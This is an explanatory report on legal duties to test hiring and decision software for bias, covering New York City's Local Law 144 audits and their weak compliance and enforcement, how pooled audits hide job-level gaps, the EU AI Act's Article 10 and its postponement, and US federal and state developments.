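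Missing data is probably a bigger obstacle to testing outside hospitals. American hospitals usually record patients' race, but lenders usually don't record applicants' race, and the DWP's systems did not allow it to test by race or gender. Missing data can make some tests impossible for these organisations. But sometimes the organisation itself chose not to collect the data, and one with a strong enough reason to test could often ask a sample of people for it.

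## Whether a legal duty to test changes practice

A law can give organisations a reason to test for bias when they otherwise have little, and supporters of a legal duty argue that nothing else will. A duty that covers everyone also keeps an honest organisation from being the only one to publish unfavourable figures. Sceptics expect mandatory tests to become a formality, in which organisations calculate what the rule specifies, pick the data that suit them and advertise the result as proof of fairness. The best evidence on this dispute comes from New York City, which has required employers to test hiring software for bias since July 2023.

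### What New York City requires

Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to choose among candidates for a job or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers can therefore use the same program while only one has to test it.

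The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. That share may be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 520 from group A and 480 from group B score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them come from group A, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

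The law does not require anyone to examine the training data. The city placed the duty to test on employers, most of whom rent their tools from vendors. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data. The audit also does not cover age or disability.

The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool selects Black applicants at half the rate of white ones complies with the law by posting that figure. Other discrimination laws still apply, so the posted figure could help someone sue. The law's supporters hoped that publicity and job seekers avoiding biased employers would push companies towards fairer tools.

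### Who published an audit

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers who checked their work found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (5%) had posted a report.

These figures do not prove that any employer broke the law. An employer without a visible report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might have sent notices by email, put the report where the students did not find it, or broken the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere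 but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York. The law changed that company's practice, but nobody knows whether the people who now screen its New York applicants are fairer than the tools.

Some employers appear to have tested their tools without publishing the results. According to auditors in a companion study, some clients paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Withholding results may be rational, because the largest fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. A duty to publish also gives employers more reason to fear that testing will create evidence against them.

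### What the audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting each tool used for one kind of job as one audit. The law requires a new audit every year, but they found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the results of compelled tests always favor the company that pays for them. It also seems to contradict *Null Compliance*, which found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 it examined. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. If each ratio were as likely to be low as those in *Null Compliance*, an audit with 20 ratios would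 still contain at least one low ratio more than a third of the time. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

The figures are often unreliable. An impact ratio measured against the most-selected group cannot exceed 1, but 54% of audits had at least one that did. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. About 16% of the reports relied on "test data" instead of real applicants, which the law allows when an employer has too few applicants of its own. In one such audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats real people.

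Missing information about race and sex is a more common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Auditors must leave out applicants whose group they do not know, though they have to state how many there are. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, and all of them might belong to the group in question, its true selection rate lies between

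selected ÷ (applicants + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and half of the white applicants, so the reported impact ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants gave no race. If all 50 were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 30% (if none of the 50 were selected) or as high as 63% (if all were), and the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to about 1.3. Across the audits that stated how many people had missing demographic data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this kind of assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed instead that these people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

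Employers and vendors nevertheless made strong claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, though the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it had no demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor reported a failure.

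### How the city enforced it

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waits for complaints instead of looking for breaches. This works poorly for this law because a rejected applicant is unlikely to know that software was involved, let alone whether the law covers it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The Comptroller's staff also checked what 32 companies had posted and found at least 17 potential problems, where the department had found one.

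The Comptroller counted potential problems, not companies, so the count does not mean that half of the companies had broken the law. But both sets of officials reviewed the same public documents. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which suggests that it missed the problems because it lacked effort or expertise, not access. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. The firm sells bias audits, so it would benefit if employers followed this advice.

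The evidence therefore supports the sceptics about how this law has worked, but not about legal duties in general. Employers decide whether the law covers them and need not act on a bad result, and enforcement relies on complaints from people who cannot see the breach, so the law was never likely to achieve much. Nobody collected comparable figures before July 2023, so it is impossible to tell whether hiring tools in New York have become fairer. Comparing the 2023 and 2024 audits can't settle this either, because most don't record whether the vendor changed the tool in between.

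### How a pooled audit hides a gap

An employer can follow the city's rules exactly and still miss discrimination in particular jobs, because the rules let auditors combine data from many jobs and from different employers that use the same tool. The following example uses an invented tool that screens for two jobs.

| | Group A applicants | Group A selected | Group B applicants | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
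|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 200 | 60 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Warehouse worker | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs combined | 2,000 | 1,100 (55%) | 1,200 | 660 (55%) | 1.00 |

The combined audit shows perfect equality. Group B's applicants mostly apply for the warehouse job, where the tool selects more people from both groups, and this exactly offsets their poor results as analysts. Pooling can also show a gap that no single job has, if one group tends to apply for jobs that are harder to get.

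Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) showed in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that pooling hides gaps in real hiring. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, which the vendor pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model recommends some of them to the employer. To train each model, pymetrics uses the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job as examples of success and compares them with the results of random people from its database. The model therefore learns to recommend applicants who resemble the current staff.

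The researchers first calculated recommendation rates for all positions together, then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the hundreds of tests they ran.

| Applicants | Recommended, all positions combined | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact |
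|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Every pooled ratio comfortably satisfies the four-fifths rule, as the vendor's researchers had reported. But about a tenth of the positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. Even combining positions by type of occupation usually hid the adverse impact.

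The company had tried to prevent this. It aims to remove bias from every model before use, and outside researchers it paid confirmed that the seven models they inspected had been built to avoid adverse impact. But a model that passes a bias test on the data used to build it can still fail one on the people who apply. This is a reason to keep testing systems while they are in use, which New York, at least, requires once a year.

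The study is limited evidence about the New York law because its data end before the law took effect and cover one vendor, whose games may differ from software that reads CVs. About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers also had no measure of who would have done the job well, so they cannot say whether any of the gaps were unlawful or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well.

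Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position, but note that the city's guidance may call for pooling positions instead. Federal hiring guidelines also treat each job separately. However, jobs with few applicants are hard to test. With 100 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, selection rates of 50% and 33% give an impact ratio of 0.67, yet chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. In the study, only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. An auditor could report both position-level and pooled figures, using the pooled figures as a supplement for jobs with too few applicants to judge alone.

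### The European duty to examine the data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, directly regulates the training data of "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit and public benefits. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and holds the data.

*Article 10*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who uses medical costs as a proxy for medical need would have to write that down, and a reviewer could then question it. The later parts of the article, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, require providers to examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must also take suitable measures to detect,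 prevent and mitigate those biases, and must identify gaps in the data. The article specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, the feedback loop that worries critics of predictive policing.

Article 10 also requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and complete as possible. The European Commission's *Article 10* page summarises this as a duty to use data that are "free of errors", which is stricter than the law. The law's wording is more realistic, but it lets providers argue that they did what they could. Article 10 doesn't specify a fairness measure or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

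Article 10 addresses more of the causes of bias than New York's law does, but a provider could follow the whole procedure and still miss bias. For example, a college whose selectors had rejected everyone from one district could compare its records with its applicants, document its labels and find nothing obviously wrong. Amsterdam did much of what Article 10 requires, including reweighting its data, and its welfare model still produced biased results in the pilot. The strongest reason to expect some benefit from the requirement is that most organisations have done far less than Amsterdam.

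### Permission to use data on race

The AI Act originally contained an exception to Europe's restrictions on "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 law that amends the AI Act, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to those that develop or use other AI systems. The Omnibus's preamble calls finding and correcting bias a "substantial public interest".

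The conditions are strict. An organisation may use such data only if:

- the check is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- it limits re-use of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonyms, and controls who can see them
- no other party receives the data or has access to them
- it deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
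- it records why it needed them.

In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked that the exception remain limited to what is strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps that phrase.

Some of these safeguards could hinder good testing. If no other party may have access to the data, a provider may find it hard to bring in an independent auditor, as New York requires. Corrections can also fail to last, as Amsterdam's did, so a provider that must delete the data after correcting a bias will need to collect them again to check whether the correction has lasted.

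The exception does not oblige anybody to test, and the new article states that its wider version creates no duty to look for bias either. The exception does remove an excuse for not testing, which matters most for organisations that wanted to compare ethnic groups but believed the law stopped them. The restriction never applied to age and sex, because they are not special categories.

### The postponement

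The European Union has postponed Article 10 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The official reason is that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This concern is reasonable, because a duty to prevent bias "appropriately" is hard to follow or enforce when nobody has defined what is appropriate. But the delay means that Europe has no results by which to judge the law more than two years after it entered into force.

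Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Other copies of the same model may stay on sale on the same terms. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private lender or employer could keep using an old system indefinitely. The exemption could discourage companies from improving their systems. If retraining a model on recent records counts as a significant change, a company can avoid the data rules by continuing to use a model trained on old records.

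### The American retreat and the states

No federal law in the United States generally requires employers or lenders to test their AI systems for bias. The pressure to test came mainly from disparate impact law, because an employer that could be liable for a neutral tool's results had reason to check them. That pressure has weakened since 2025, when President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In 2026, the effects test was removed from the credit regulation, and the Justice Department issued an opinion against the hiring guidelines.

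Defenders of the retreat share the mortgage lenders' worry that disparate-impact liability encourages decisions by race, and some methods of equalising selection rates do take race into account. Opponents reply that a model has no intentions to prove, so a rule limited to intentional discrimination would leave most harm from biased data without a remedy. Current law also supports the opponents, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal it. Applicants can therefore still sue even if federal agencies do not.

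Several states are moving the other way. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, says state and local regulators are speeding up their efforts. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses. It also bans them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. The law does not require an audit, so employers must decide for themselves how to check whether they comply.

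California adopted regulations in 2025 that make bias testing relevant to discrimination claims but do not require it. When a claim involves an automated system, the evidence can include whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and how it responded to the results. This addresses two weaknesses of the New York law, because an employer gains little from a token test and can use evidence that it found and corrected a problem in its defense, but the rule has an effect only when someone sues.

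The most important court case concerns software vendors, which New York's law does not cover. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, says that Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday argues that its customers decide whom to hire. In 2024 the court allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, and in 2025 it let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. In mid-2026 the judge was considering whether Workday can also be liable under California law, according to HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

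If vendors are liable, the companies that own the models and training data have a direct reason to test them, and a court can order them to hand over evidence that a New York auditor never sees. But litigation is slow. Mobley sued in February 2023, and more than three years later the court was still deciding which claims could go ahead.
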